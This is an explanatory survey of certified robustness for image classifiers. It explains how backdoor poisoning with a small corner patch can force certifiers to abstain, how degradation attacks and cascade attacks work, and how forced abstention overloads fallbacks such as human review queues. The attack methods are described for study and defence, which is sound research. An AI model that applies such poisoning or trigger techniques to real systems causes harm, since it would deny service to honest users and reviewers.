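# Certified defences that abstain, and how poisoned training data can force them to

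## How a certified defence decides to answer or abstain

A certified defence is a machine-learning classifier with a procedure that tries to prove that slightly changing the input would not change the answer. If the proof succeeds, the system returns the answer. If it fails, the system abstains, which means that it withholds the model's prediction and a fallback (a simpler model, a slower check, a person or a plain refusal) deals with the input. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, showed that an attacker can deliberately cause abstention. The attacker first slips doctored images into the model's training data; one per cent was enough in their experiments. The trained model behaves normally in tests. When the attacker later submits an image with a small white patch in one corner, the proof fails and the system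 hands the image to its fallback. Every proof that the system has issued remains valid. This is called an availability attack because it stops the system from giving useful service, whereas an integrity attack makes a system give wrong answers.

### What a certifier proves

Certified defences came out of the study of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets them wrong. Developers can search for such inputs by attacking their own model, but failing to find any doesn't prove that none exist. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. A standard attack on an image of an eight used 200 steps and ten random restarts, and the network still classified the worst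 image the attack found as an eight. An exhaustive search, limited to the same distance from the original image, then found one that the network classified as a two.

The defender first chooses a perturbation set S(x), the changed versions of an input x that the proof must cover. Often S(x) contains every input within some distance ε of x. Two common measures of the distance between images are L∞, the largest change to any single pixel, and L2, the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Even a small set contains far too many images to check one at a time. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, and Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* that allowing just two values per pixel gives 2⁷⁸⁴ images.

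A certifier is a procedure that replaces the enumeration with a proof. For a model f, it amounts to a function with two values:

C(x) = 1 if the certifier proves that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x);
C(x) = 0 otherwise.

The proof for one input is called that input's certificate. It shows only that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a model classifies an image of a seven as a one, and does the same for every nearby image, the wrong prediction can still be certified.

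A certifier is sound if it returns C(x) = 1 only when the prediction is constant over S(x). Sound certifiers differ in what C(x) = 0 means. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) defines a complete certifier as one that returns 0 only when it has found an adversarial example. An incomplete certifier also returns 0 when it cannot finish the proof, so a 0 may mean either that the prediction is fragile or that the method was too coarse. Exact certification is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units (units that output max(0, v) for an input v), which means that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) reported that an exact solver could need several hours for one input to a network of 300 neurons. Certifiers for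 larger networks are therefore nearly always incomplete, and a system that relies on one will sometimes abstain on safe inputs.

A sound certifier can also be useless. A certifier that returned 0 for every input would never issue a false certificate, but Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, calls such a certifier vacuous. An availability attack makes a sound certifier behave more like this on inputs the attacker chooses.

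Most soundness proofs assume that the network computes with exact real numbers, but deployed networks round. Murray gave a formally verified certifier a digit classifier whose weights he had altered so that one layer added a very large constant and the next subtracted it. The two cancel in exact arithmetic, so the change made no difference to the certifier. On a real machine, rounding left large errors after the subtraction, and for 24 of the 9,549 test images that the certifier had approved, Murray found a nearby image that the network classified differently. The same search on normally trained networks found no such case at the standard distances. The patch attack doesn't need false certificates, as Murray's does, so it would work just as well against a flawless certifier.

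### Certification by bounding the scores

A classifier ends by computing one score per class and predicts the class with the highest. Bound-based certifiers work out how far each score could move when the input ranges over S(x). The simplest version, interval bound propagation, which Gowal and colleagues used to train certifiable networks, goes through the network layer by layer:

1. Replace every pixel value v by the interval from v − ε to v + ε.
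2. At a linear layer with weights W and offsets b, describe the incoming intervals by their midpoints μ and half-widths r. The outgoing midpoints are Wμ + b and the outgoing half-widths are |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights.
3. At an activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU, apply the function to both ends of each interval.
4. At the output, read off an interval for each class score. Issue a certificate if the lower end for the predicted class lies above the upper end for every other class.

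Suppose a classifier with three classes gives an image the scores 2.5, 1.1 and −0.2, and so predicts the first class. The certifier computes these intervals for the chosen ε:

| Class | Score | Interval, first case | Interval, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (predicted) | 2.5 | [2.1, 3.0] | [1.2, 3.0] |
| 2 | 1.1 | [0.4, 1.8] | [0.4, 1.8] |
| 3 | −0.2 | [−1.0, 0.5] | [−1.0, 0.5] |

In the first case, the score for class 1 can fall no lower than 2.1, and the score for its nearest rival, class 2, can rise no higher than 1.8. No permitted change can reverse their order, so the system answers. In the second case, the interval for class 1 reaches down to 1.2 and overlaps the interval for class 2. The certifier can no longer rule out a nearby image on which class 2 wins, so the system abstains, even though the actual image has the same scores and predicted class as before. An attacker can therefore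 force abstention without changing the prediction, by widening an interval or narrowing the gap between two scores until the intervals overlap.

The overlap may reflect a real adversarial example, or it may arise because the calculated bounds are too loose. Interval arithmetic produces loose bounds because it ignores how quantities depend on one another. Singh and colleagues illustrate their certifier, DeepPoly, with a network that takes two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. One neuron computes x₁ + x₂ and another x₁ − x₂, so each lies between −2 and 2, and after a ReLU each lies between 0 and 2. A later neuron adds the two results. Interval arithmetic gives it an upper bound of 4, but x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ cannot both equal 2, and the neuron's true maximum is 2.

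DeepPoly recovers part of the loss by bounding each neuron above and below with linear formulas in terms of earlier neurons. In the example, each ReLU output is at most half its input plus 1. Adding the two formulas cancels x₂ and leaves x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. Back-substitution carries such formulas back through the layers until only input pixels remain. CROWN, by Zhang and colleagues, likewise encloses each activation function between two straight lines and carries the lines back to the input, where a closed formula gives the largest and smallest possible values. DeepPoly is among the most widely used certifiers of its type, according to *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025).

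The two-pixel network also shows that a certifier can issue a certificate even when the output intervals overlap. DeepPoly bounds the network's two output scores by [1, 5.5] and [0, 2]. Both scores contain the same neuron as a term, so subtracting the second from the first cancels that term and leaves a difference of at least 1, which means the first class always wins. A certifier that bounds this difference will issue a certificate, while one that compares the intervals will return 0. The abstention rate, the share of inputs on which a system abstains, therefore depends on the certifier as well as the model.

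More precise bounds take longer to compute. Interval propagation takes about as long as running the network twice, whereas CROWN needed about a minute on one processor core for a network of more than 10,000 neurons. A third approach does most of the computation in advance by finding a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the gap between two scores can change as the input changes. It then certifies an input whenever the gap between the top score and each rival exceeds L × ε. With the scores above, the gap to class 2 is 1.4; if L were 4 and ε were 0.1, the gap would need to exceed 0.4, so the system would answer. According to Murray, such a check takes milliseconds per input.

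How tight these bounds are depends heavily on training. Interval bounds are often too loose to be useful on an ordinary network, but Gowal and colleagues found that a network can adapt to them if its training rewards narrow intervals and wide gaps. A model therefore learns certifiability from its data, as it does accuracy, and an attacker who can alter the data can damage both.

### Randomised smoothing

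Bounds become too loose or too slow on very large networks. Randomised smoothing avoids looking inside the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take any classifier f, add Gaussian random noise of standard deviation σ to an input many times over, and let f classify each noisy copy. The smoothed classifier's prediction is the class that wins the most copies. If the winner's probability is p_A and the runner-up's is p_B, the prediction is constant for every change of L2 length less than

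R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. R is the certified radius. It grows with the noise level and with the winner's lead.

With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If an attacker shifts the input by δ, the noisy copies shift with it, and class A may lose some of them. Among classifiers that give A a share p_A before the shift, the one that loses the most copies has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its share for A after the shift is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. This share stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), so within that radius the real classifier must also keep its majority for A. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote alone cannot justify a larger radius.

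Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it. In their experiments, Cohen and colleagues first classified 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class. They then classified 100,000 fresh copies to compute a lower confidence bound on p_A, and used one minus that bound as the upper limit on the probability of any other class. If the lower bound exceeds one half, the procedure returns the class and the radius; otherwise it abstains. The certificate holds with a stated probability, 99.9 per cent in most of their tests, whereas certificates from interval and linear bounds are deterministic.

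A system built on smoothing can abstain for two reasons. One is an indecisive vote. For plain prediction without a radius, Cohen and colleagues apply a statistical test to the counts of the top two classes and abstain if the lead could be due to chance. At their usual setting, a 60 to 40 split among 100 copies fails the test, but the same split among 1,000 passes easily. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their classifier abstained on 12 per cent of ordinary images with 100 copies each, 4 per cent with 1,000 and 1 per cent with 10,000. Using more copies therefore removes most of these abstentions, unless the true probabilities of the top two classes are nearly equal.

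The other reason to abstain is that the certified radius is smaller than the system requires. If σ is 0.5 and the operator requires a certified radius of at least 0.5, the lower bound on p_A must reach about 84 per cent. A bound of 80 per cent gives the vote a clear winner but certifies a radius of only 0.42, so the system abstains. On ImageNet photographs, an L2 radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel from black to white, or to change a thousand pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255. The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if every copy falls into the same class, it takes roughly 100,000 copies to certify a radius of 4σ with 99.9 per cent confidence.

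### Certifying before deployment and at run time

The same certifier can be used in two ways, only one of which produces abstentions. In offline certification, a developer runs it on held-out data before deployment and reports the average of C(x), the share of inputs that receive a certificate. Mangal and colleagues use a stricter measure, the share of inputs on which the model is both certified and correct. An input with C(x) = 0 only lowers the score slightly, since no user is waiting for an answer.

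In online certification, the system runs the certifier on each input as it arrives. Mangal and colleagues write the combined system as a function that returns f(x) if C(x) = 1 and otherwise returns ⊥, a symbol for "no answer". They prove that if the system answers, altering the input by at most ε before it arrived did not change the class. The original lies within ε of the input the system received, so it is inside the certified set and the model would have given it the same class. A ⊥ comes with no comparable guarantee, and they note in a footnote that an adversary can exploit the failed check to make the model less useful.

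Only fast certification methods can run online. Certifying one ImageNet photograph by smoothing took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on their hardware, against 0.15 seconds for a plain smoothed prediction from 100 copies. Mangal and colleagues consider that smoothing and linear bounds require too much computation for use on live inputs, and favour Lipschitz checks. Much of the published evidence on certified models therefore comes from offline tests. A model that certifies 95 per cent of held-out images should abstain on about 5 per cent of live ones, but only if the live inputs resemble the held-out ones, as Lorenz and colleagues stress. An attacker can make the live inputs differ.

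### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Poisoning means changing or adding training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. Attackers can often get access to training data easily. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, mention that an attacker can put poisoned data online and wait for developers to scrape it, or contribute it to a crowdsourced collection. Their attack used poisoned images to shrink the certified radii of one class.

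A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Triggers can be blocks of pixels, faint changes spread over the whole image, or real objects such as a sticker on a road sign or a pair of glasses. Without the trigger, the model works as its developer expects, so ordinary testing misses the backdoor. Attackers have mostly used backdoors to force a chosen wrong label. Lorenz and colleagues planted one that makes certification fail (C(x) = 0) on triggered inputs but barely affects accuracy or certification on clean inputs. They considered both an attacker who can only add poisoned samples and a supplier who trains the model and sells it with the backdoor included.

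Their trigger was a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in the upper left corner, which visibly covers 16 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit. The perturbation sets in their experiments allowed each pixel to change by at most 0.01 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Where the corner was black, the patch changes each of its pixels by 1, twenty times the largest permitted amount. The patch is also too large when measured by L2 distance, since sixteen changes of 1 give a distance of 4, while the MNIST certifier that Murray examined used a radius of 0.3.

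Let x be a clean image and t(x) the same image with the patch. The certificate for x covers a set of inputs, S(x), that does not include t(x). The certifier therefore has to attempt a new proof for S(t(x)), in a region where the poisoned training has left the class scores close together. The attempt fails, as it should, so C(t(x)) = 0 even though C(x) = 1 for the same model. A developer who certified only clean images will have seen only C(x) = 1.

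Enlarging the perturbation set to include the patch would not fix the scheme. Under the L∞ measure, ε would have to be 1, so the set around any image would contain every possible image. A sound certifier could then approve a prediction only if the model gave the same answer for every image.

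## What forced abstention costs a system

When the patch makes certification fail, the damage depends on what the system does next. Lorenz and colleagues built their threat model, a description of an attacker's goals and abilities, around the system's response. Earlier researchers had mostly studied certifiers in isolation and written little about how a system should handle abstentions.

### What the attacker can do

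Lorenz and colleagues call the malicious supplier's position direct access, because the supplier trains the model and can choose what the training optimises. They consider it realistic because much of a deep-learning product's value lies in its training data and procedure, so suppliers prefer to keep those to themselves and sell the finished model. The buyer then cannot know how the model was trained. An attacker with indirect access can only add a few samples to the training data and cannot edit existing ones. With either kind of access, the attacker must also be able to put the trigger on inputs once the system is running.

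It hardly matters to the attacker whether the model labels triggered inputs correctly, as long as certification fails on them. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't test for it, and one who did know it would notice the missing certificates even if the labels were correct.

If the developer certifies only before deployment, the system will answer triggered inputs without any sign that their predictions lack certificates. Certifying at run time identifies these predictions, but the system then sends every input that fails certification to the fallback.

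### Two kinds of fallback

Lorenz and colleagues argue that a fallback will in practice sacrifice either availability or integrity, by which they mean how well the system does its task while under attack. A system with unlimited time and money could avoid this by sending every doubtful input to a panel of experts, but real systems have deadlines and budgets.

Some fallbacks still give an answer, but a worse one. The system can switch to a simpler model that is more robust but less accurate, or to hand-written rules. At the extreme, it can always return the same answer, which no attacker can influence but which is of little or no use.

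Other fallbacks protect the quality of the answers but give up availability. An authentication system can refuse access when it cannot establish who the user is, and a vehicle can stop when its obstacle detection fails. A system can also examine the input further, by running a more precise certifier or asking a person. A more precise certifier helps if the original one failed because its bounds were loose. But if the poisoning has left a real adversarial example close to the triggered input, even an exact certifier must return 0, and the system still needs another fallback after the slower check.

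An availability attack on the model can therefore compromise the integrity of the whole system. A car that switches to a cruder sign reader keeps driving but misreads more signs. Some systems learn which of several experts should handle each input, and attackers can target that choice too. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) reports attacks that significantly degraded such systems.

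### Average utility and average cost

Lorenz and colleagues give one formula for each kind of fallback. If the system keeps answering, its average utility is

u_total = (1 − a) × u_model + a × u_fallback,

where a is the abstention rate and utility measures how good the answers are, for example as the share that are correct. If the system spends more on the inputs it abstains on, its average cost per input is

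c_total = c_model + a × c_fallback.

The system has to run the model on every input before it can abstain, so the model's total running time isn't reduced by a factor of (1 − a), where a is the abstention rate. The fallback can take far longer than the model. A person needs at least seconds for a classification that a machine makes in a few milliseconds, which is about a thousand times as long. The person's wages are an additional expense.

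In this invented example, the model has a utility of 0.98 and costs 1 unit per input. The fallback could be a simpler model with a utility of 0.80 or a person who costs 1,000 units. The system abstains on 2 per cent of clean inputs and 90 per cent of triggered ones.

| Share of inputs with the trigger | Abstention rate | Utility with the simpler model | Cost with the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 0.976 | 21 |
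| 10% | 10.8% | 0.961 | 109 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.818 | 901 |

Utility falls in proportion to the gap between the model and the fallback, so the attack barely reduces it if the fallback is nearly as good as the model. Cost rises much faster, to about 43 times its normal level in the last row. But to force an abstention rate of 90 per cent, an attacker must put the trigger on every input, and few attackers control all of a system's traffic. An attacker who controls a tenth of the traffic causes only a small loss of utility.

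### When the fallback fills up

Both formulas describe averages and assume that the fallback can take any number of cases. Lorenz and colleagues point out that real resources run out. In another invented example, a service receives 100,000 requests a day and abstains on 2 per cent of them, which sends 2,000 cases to reviewers who can handle 4,000. An attacker then sends extra requests that carry the trigger, and 90 per cent of these cause abstention. About 2,220 of them a day add another 2,000 cases and use up the spare capacity, although the overall abstention rate rises only from 2 to 3.9 per cent. If the service used the simpler model as its fallback instead of reviewers, its utility would fall only from 0.976 to 0.973.

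A backlog builds when more cases arrive than the reviewers can handle. With 5,000 triggered requests a day, the reviewers receive 6,500 cases and finish 4,000, leaving 2,500 unfinished. After ten days, 25,000 cases are waiting, and a new one waits more than six days for review. The 2,000 cases a day that come from honest users wait in the same queue.

Lorenz and colleagues conclude that a fallback must be able to handle the system's full load. Here that would mean at least 25 times as many reviewers.

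### Two hypothetical targets

Lorenz and colleagues describe two hypothetical systems that such an attack could disrupt. In their experiments, they classified still images and did not test cars or apps.

One example is a self-driving car that reads traffic signs and asks the driver to take over when certification fails. Carmakers buy many components from suppliers, and in this scenario the attacker uses the supply chain to plant a backdoor in the model before the carmaker receives it. The trigger is an inconspicuous sticker. Once it is on a sign, every car with that model that passes will hand control to its driver, and the attacker doesn't need to send any further inputs. The requests don't form a queue because each car has its own driver, but self-driving stops working wherever there is a sticker.

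The other is an app store that scans every new app and update for malware and sends uncertified cases to human reviewers. The store trains its model on public malware datasets, which the attacker has poisoned. The trigger is an inconspicuous piece of code that the attacker can put into their own apps or into a library that many developers use. If the trigger is in a library, honest developers unknowingly submit apps that contain it, so blocking the attacker's account would not help. With the invented figures above, the reviewers would reach their limit if about 2,270 of the 100,000 ordinary submissions contained the library. Updates, including any that fix security holes, would then be late.

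### Older attacks on availability

Security researchers described the parts of this attack long before anyone applied them to certifiers. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) classified attacks by three properties in *The security of machine learning*. An attack is causative if it influences the training data and exploratory if it only exploits the trained model. It violates integrity if it lets harmful inputs through, or availability if it causes a denial of service. It can also be targeted at particular inputs or indiscriminate.

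A backdoor that forces abstention is a causative availability attack. Barreno and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that retrains on incoming mail. The attacker sends spam padded with words from ordinary correspondence, so the filter learns to associate those words with spam and blocks legitimate messages. They also describe Chung and Mok's attack on Autograph, a system that writes rules to block network worms. The attacking machine first scans the network so that Autograph classifies it as infected. It then imitates normal traffic to a chosen resource, and Autograph writes rules that block that resource's legitimate users.

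In these cases the classifier labels harmless inputs as harmful, and Barreno and colleagues define availability mainly through such false positives. An abstention doesn't fit that definition, because the system gives no label. SpamBayes, the spam filter in their experiments, could mark a message "unsure", but they left classifiers with more than two outputs for future work. The poisoned spam filter is also easier to detect than a backdoor, because it mishandles ordinary mail that its owner can test.

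The attack still does not fit neatly into a more recent classification of attacks. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, lists data poisoning among attacks on availability, but classes backdoors as attacks on integrity and describes them as causing misclassification. A tester who relied on that description might check whether a suspected trigger changes the label, but not whether it stops the defence from issuing a certificate.

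The idea of overloading the fallback comes from work on ordinary software. Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, observed that many programs use methods that are fast on average but very slow in rare cases, which an attacker can trigger on purpose. Their main example is the hash table, which spreads items over many buckets so that a program can find each one quickly. If every item lands in the same bucket, the program may have to search all the earlier items whenever it adds one, so the time to add n items grows with n² instead of n. Inputs chosen to collide in this way raised a running time in the Perl programming language from two seconds to almost two hours. In another test, a server running the intrusion detection system Bro was dropping as much as 71 per cent of its traffic after six minutes of chosen packets, which needed less bandwidth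 than a dial-up modem provides.

Lorenz and colleagues use the same term for attacks that keep triggering a fallback that uses more resources. Crosby and Wallach's attacker has to find slow cases in software that other people designed, whereas a poisoner creates them during training. Programs can defend well against the older attack by picking their hash function at random from a suitable family, because the attacker can then no longer predict which inputs collide. A poisoner doesn't need to predict which inputs will work, because they chose the trigger themselves.

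Barreno and colleagues noted that spam filters that process images are slower than those that read text, so an attacker could delay other mail by sending many pictures. They suspected that such attacks were uncommon because an attacker who only wants to cause a denial of service, and has no control over training, usually has easier ways to do it. This is also a fair objection to the certifier attack. In the queue example, however, an attacker without a backdoor would need to double the traffic, sending about 100,000 ordinary requests a day, to create 2,000 extra cases. With the trigger, the attacker needs only about 2,220 requests. The reduction is smaller if the attacker already knows which ordinary inputs fail certification.

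### Theories in which abstention does no harm

Some theory leaves the cost of forced abstention out altogether. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, study a learner that receives a stream of random inputs into which an adversary can insert any number of its own. They measure the learner's error as

wrong predictions + abstentions on inputs that the adversary did not insert.

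Abstaining on an inserted input adds nothing to the learner's error. If the learner knows the distribution of the clean inputs, it can keep its total error over T rounds to the order of d² log T, where d measures the complexity of the rules it is choosing among, however many inputs the adversary inserts. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) removes the need to know the distribution but still doesn't penalise abstaining on corrupted inputs. By this measure, abstaining on the 5,000 triggered requests in the queue example would add no error, although honest users wait for days. Goel and colleagues motivate their model with a self-driving car that hands control to its driver, a handover that Lorenz and colleagues count as damage.

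Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025), in *When In Doubt, Abstain*, do charge for abstention, and still prove that a designer who abstains optimally is never worse off for having the option. Their subject is strategic classification, in which people change how they appear to a classifier to get a decision they want, as when a job seeker lies on a CV. The designer first announces a classifier f and a rule r, where r(z) = 1 means that the decision on z stands and r(z) = 0 means abstention. A person with true features x then presents the features z that maximise

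f(z)r(z) − γ × dist(z, x).

Here f(z) = 1 is a favourable decision, dist(z, x) is how far the person has moved from the truth, and γ sets the penalty for moving. The designer loses up to 1 for each wrong decision and a fixed amount c for each abstention.

The proof is that the designer can choose a rule that never abstains. Everyone then behaves as they would if abstention did not exist, so the designer's loss is the same too. The best rule therefore cannot give a higher loss.

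Abstention can also deter cheating. In a worked case from Alkarmi and colleagues, features are spread evenly between −2 and 2, everyone above 0 is qualified, and moving is hard enough that nobody will move further than 1. A designer who cannot abstain accepts anyone who presents 0 or more, so unqualified people between −1 and 0 move up to 0 and are accepted, for an expected loss of 0.25. If the designer abstains on everything between −1 and 1, those people would have to move further than 1 to be accepted, so they stay put. With c = 0.2, the expected loss falls to 0.05. When moving is easy, though, they find that abstention can increase the average amount of cheating by unqualified people.

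In the formula above, abstention is worth no more to a person than rejection, but an attacker who wants to fill a review queue benefits from abstention. For this availability attacker, the first term would be 1 − r(z), which rewards abstention. The proof still holds, because the attacker gains nothing if the designer never abstains. But widening the range of abstention, which kept unqualified people out, no longer works as a deterrent, because it gives this attacker more inputs that cause the system to abstain.

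A certified defence also cannot adopt the proof's rule of never abstaining, because it would then have to return predictions without certificates, and its users would lose the guarantee they wanted. The theorem is therefore little reassurance to an operator who has promised to abstain whenever C(x) = 0.

The game also assumes that the designer knows the classifier and foresees how people will respond to the rule. But a poisoner acts before the designer and hides the trigger, so the designer chooses the rule using clean data, on which abstention looks rare and seems to add little loss. The loss from each abstention, c, also rises once a queue fills up. Suppose the model would be wrong on 30 per cent of the inputs it passes to reviewers, with a loss of 1 for each error. At c = 0.2, abstaining reduces the average loss on these inputs by 0.1. If delays push c up to 0.5, abstaining increases it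 by 0.2.

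## Forcing abstention by changing only the input

An attacker can make a certified defence abstain without touching the training data. *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that changes an input by at most ε, which leaves its class unchanged but makes the run-time check fail. How much poisoning adds depends on how much this simpler attack can already do.

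### Why an exact certifier rejects safe inputs

Suppose that each input is a single number, the model puts positive numbers in one class and negative numbers in the other, and ε is 1. An exact certifier approves an input x whenever the interval from x − 1 to x + 1 doesn't contain 0. A clean input at 1.5 passes because its interval runs from 0.5 to 2.5. The attacker can't change its class, because they can't move it below 0.5, but they can move it to 0.6. The model still puts 0.6 in the positive class, but the interval now runs from −0.4 to 1.6. That interval contains 0, so the system abstains.

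If clean inputs are always at least 1.5 away from 0, this abstention prevents no error. An input that arrives at 0.6 must have started between 1.5 and 1.6, so the positive class is right. The check failed because of points such as −0.4, where no clean input can be.

Leino and colleagues generalise this argument. An answer is safe if the model gives the received input the same class as every valid input within ε of it. A local robustness check covers every point within ε, valid or not, so it also rejects inputs that the system could safely have answered. Tighter bounds would not help, since the certifier in the example is already exact. An operator who could describe the valid inputs precisely could run the narrower check, but nobody has such a description for photographs. Leino and colleagues also showed that these attacks work in practice against certified defences that were then state of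 the art.

On the number line, clean inputs fall into three bands:

| Distance from the boundary | Without an attack | After the worst change of up to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1 | abstains | abstains |
| more than 1, up to 2 | answers | abstains |
| more than 2 | answers | answers |

The attacker tries to move inputs into the middle band, because changes of at most 1 can only cause abstention. To get a wrong answer, the attacker would have to move an input more than 1 past the boundary.

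If the system reports a certified radius with each answer, an attacker can tell from it which inputs lie in the middle band. The position paper *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) warns that attackers can use certificates as a guide in this way.

### Certifying to twice the distance

The bottom row of the table holds for any model and any ordinary measure of distance. Suppose the model gives the same class to every point within 2ε of a clean input x, and the attacker moves x by at most ε to x′. Any point within ε of x′ is within ε + ε = 2ε of x, so it has the same class as x, and an exact certifier will approve x′.

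The converse also holds. If some point x″ within 2ε of x has a different class, the attacker can move x halfway towards it. The midpoint is within ε of x″, so even an exact certifier must abstain there. An attacker facing an exact certifier can therefore force abstention on precisely the inputs that are not robust out to 2ε. An operator can measure this exposure before deployment by certifying held-out data at both distances. If 90 per cent pass at ε and 60 per cent at 2ε, the attack can raise the abstention rate from 10 to 40 per cent.

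Training a model to be robust out to 2ε has drawbacks and is sometimes impossible. Suppose clean inputs at −1.5 and 1.5 belong to different classes. A classifier can be right about both and constant within 1 of each, because the two intervals don't meet. Within 2 of each, the intervals run from −3.5 to 0.5 and from −0.5 to 3.5, so they overlap and no classifier can be right about both inputs and constant on both intervals. Mangal and colleagues argue in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that accuracy, robustness and efficient certification need not conflict in theory if the classes are far enough apart. Doubling the robustness radius from ε to 2ε doubles the required separation from 2ε to 4ε.

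In practice, accuracy has fallen well before that limit. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives figures for networks that Wong and colleagues trained in 2018 for different L∞ distances. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Images | ε | Correct | Certified and correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.8% | 95.6% |
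| MNIST | 0.3 | 88.8% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 67.7% | 52.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 19.0% | 16.0% |

These steps triple or quadruple the distance, so they overstate the downside of doubling it, and training methods have improved since 2018. An operator who doesn't want to retrain can instead halve the run-time check's distance. A model that is robust out to ε then resists forced abstention by changes of up to ε/2, but the system's guarantee also covers only changes up to that size.

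With an incomplete certifier, a certificate out to 2ε may not be enough to prevent abstention. It proves that the model is constant around every x′, but the certifier still has to find a new proof for x′. Interval bound propagation always finds one, because a smaller box of inputs never produces wider output intervals. A Lipschitz check also always succeeds. If the gap between the scores at x exceeds L × 2ε, moving to x′ can reduce it by at most L × ε, so the gap at x′ still exceeds the L × ε that the check requires.

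Linear bounds can fail to certify a region even when they certify a larger region that contains it. DeepPoly bounds each undecided ReLU from below by either zero or the ReLU's own input, whichever line encloses the smaller area. Consider a network with one input v, whose score for the first class exceeds the other by max(0, v) + 0.5, so the first class always wins. For a clean input at −0.2 and a distance of 2, v ranges from −2.2 to 1.8. DeepPoly uses zero as the lower bound and proves that the gap is at least 0.5. If an attacker moves the input to 0.2 and the run-time check uses a distance of 1, v ranges from −0.8 to 1.2. DeepPoly now uses the other line and can prove only that the gap is at least −0.3, so the system abstains. The problem is milder for randomised smoothing. Moving an input reduces its true certified radius by at most the distance moved, but the estimate from random samples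 can still fall short by chance.

### Passing the input to another certified model

When one model can't certify an input, another might. A cascade tries several certified models in a fixed order and returns the first certified prediction. If none of them succeeds, it returns the last model's prediction without a certificate. On MNIST, at an L2 distance of 1.58, the best single model was certified and correct on 43.5 per cent of test images, and a cascade built by Wong and colleagues appeared to reach 75.6 per cent.

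Mangal, Wang and colleagues proved that a cascade can issue false certificates even when every model in it has a sound certifier. Their counterexample needs only two models and can also be shown on a number line with ε = 1. Suppose model A switches from class 1 to class 2 at −0.5, and model B does so at 1.2. The cascade tries A first.

| Input | Model A | Model B | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | class 2, no certificate | class 1, certified | class 1, certified |
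| 0.8 | class 2, certified | class 1, no certificate | class 2, certified |

The two inputs are 0.8 apart, so the cascade's certificate for 0 is false. Each model gives both inputs the same class, as its certificate guarantees. But the cascade takes its answer from B at one input and from A at the other, and neither model's certificate covers that switch. Abstaining when no model succeeds would not fix the cascade, because a model succeeds at both inputs.

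The attack that Mangal, Wang and colleagues built on this works as follows:

1. Record the class y that the cascade gives the original image.
2. List the models that give the image some other class, and add the last model in the sequence.
3. For each listed model, search within ε for a changed image on which every earlier model loses its certificate and the listed model gains one. The last model only has to predict a class other than y.
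4. Stop when the cascade's answer changes.

The search can skip other models that predict y for the original. If such a model certified a different class for the changed image, that certificate would also cover the original and contradict the model's prediction of y. To remove a certificate, the attack pushes a model's class scores towards equality. It takes 100 small steps along the gradient and pulls the image back to within ε of the original whenever a step goes too far. The attack thus forces one certified model to abstain so that another supplies the prediction.

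The table shows results for five of the fifteen cascades they tested. The last column gives the share of all test images on which the cascade was correct and the attack failed.

| Images and distance | Best single model, certified and correct | Cascade, claimed certified and correct | Attack succeeded on these | Cascade, correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞ 0.1 | 95.5% | 96.3% | 88.7% | 11.2% |
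| MNIST, L∞ 0.3 | 58.0% | 65.5% | 85.3% | 9.7% |
| MNIST, L2 1.58 | 43.5% | 75.6% | 44.7% | 43.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 2/255 | 52.7% | 64.9% | 10.5% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 36/255 | 51.7% | 58.7% | 3.4% | 56.7% |

The attack found false certificates in every cascade. Mangal, Wang and colleagues also write that a cascade is almost always less robust than its best single model, but their figures show this for only seven of the fifteen cascades, all on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, every cascade still scored above its best member's certified score. A stronger attack might lower those cascades' scores further, since a failed attack doesn't prove robustness.

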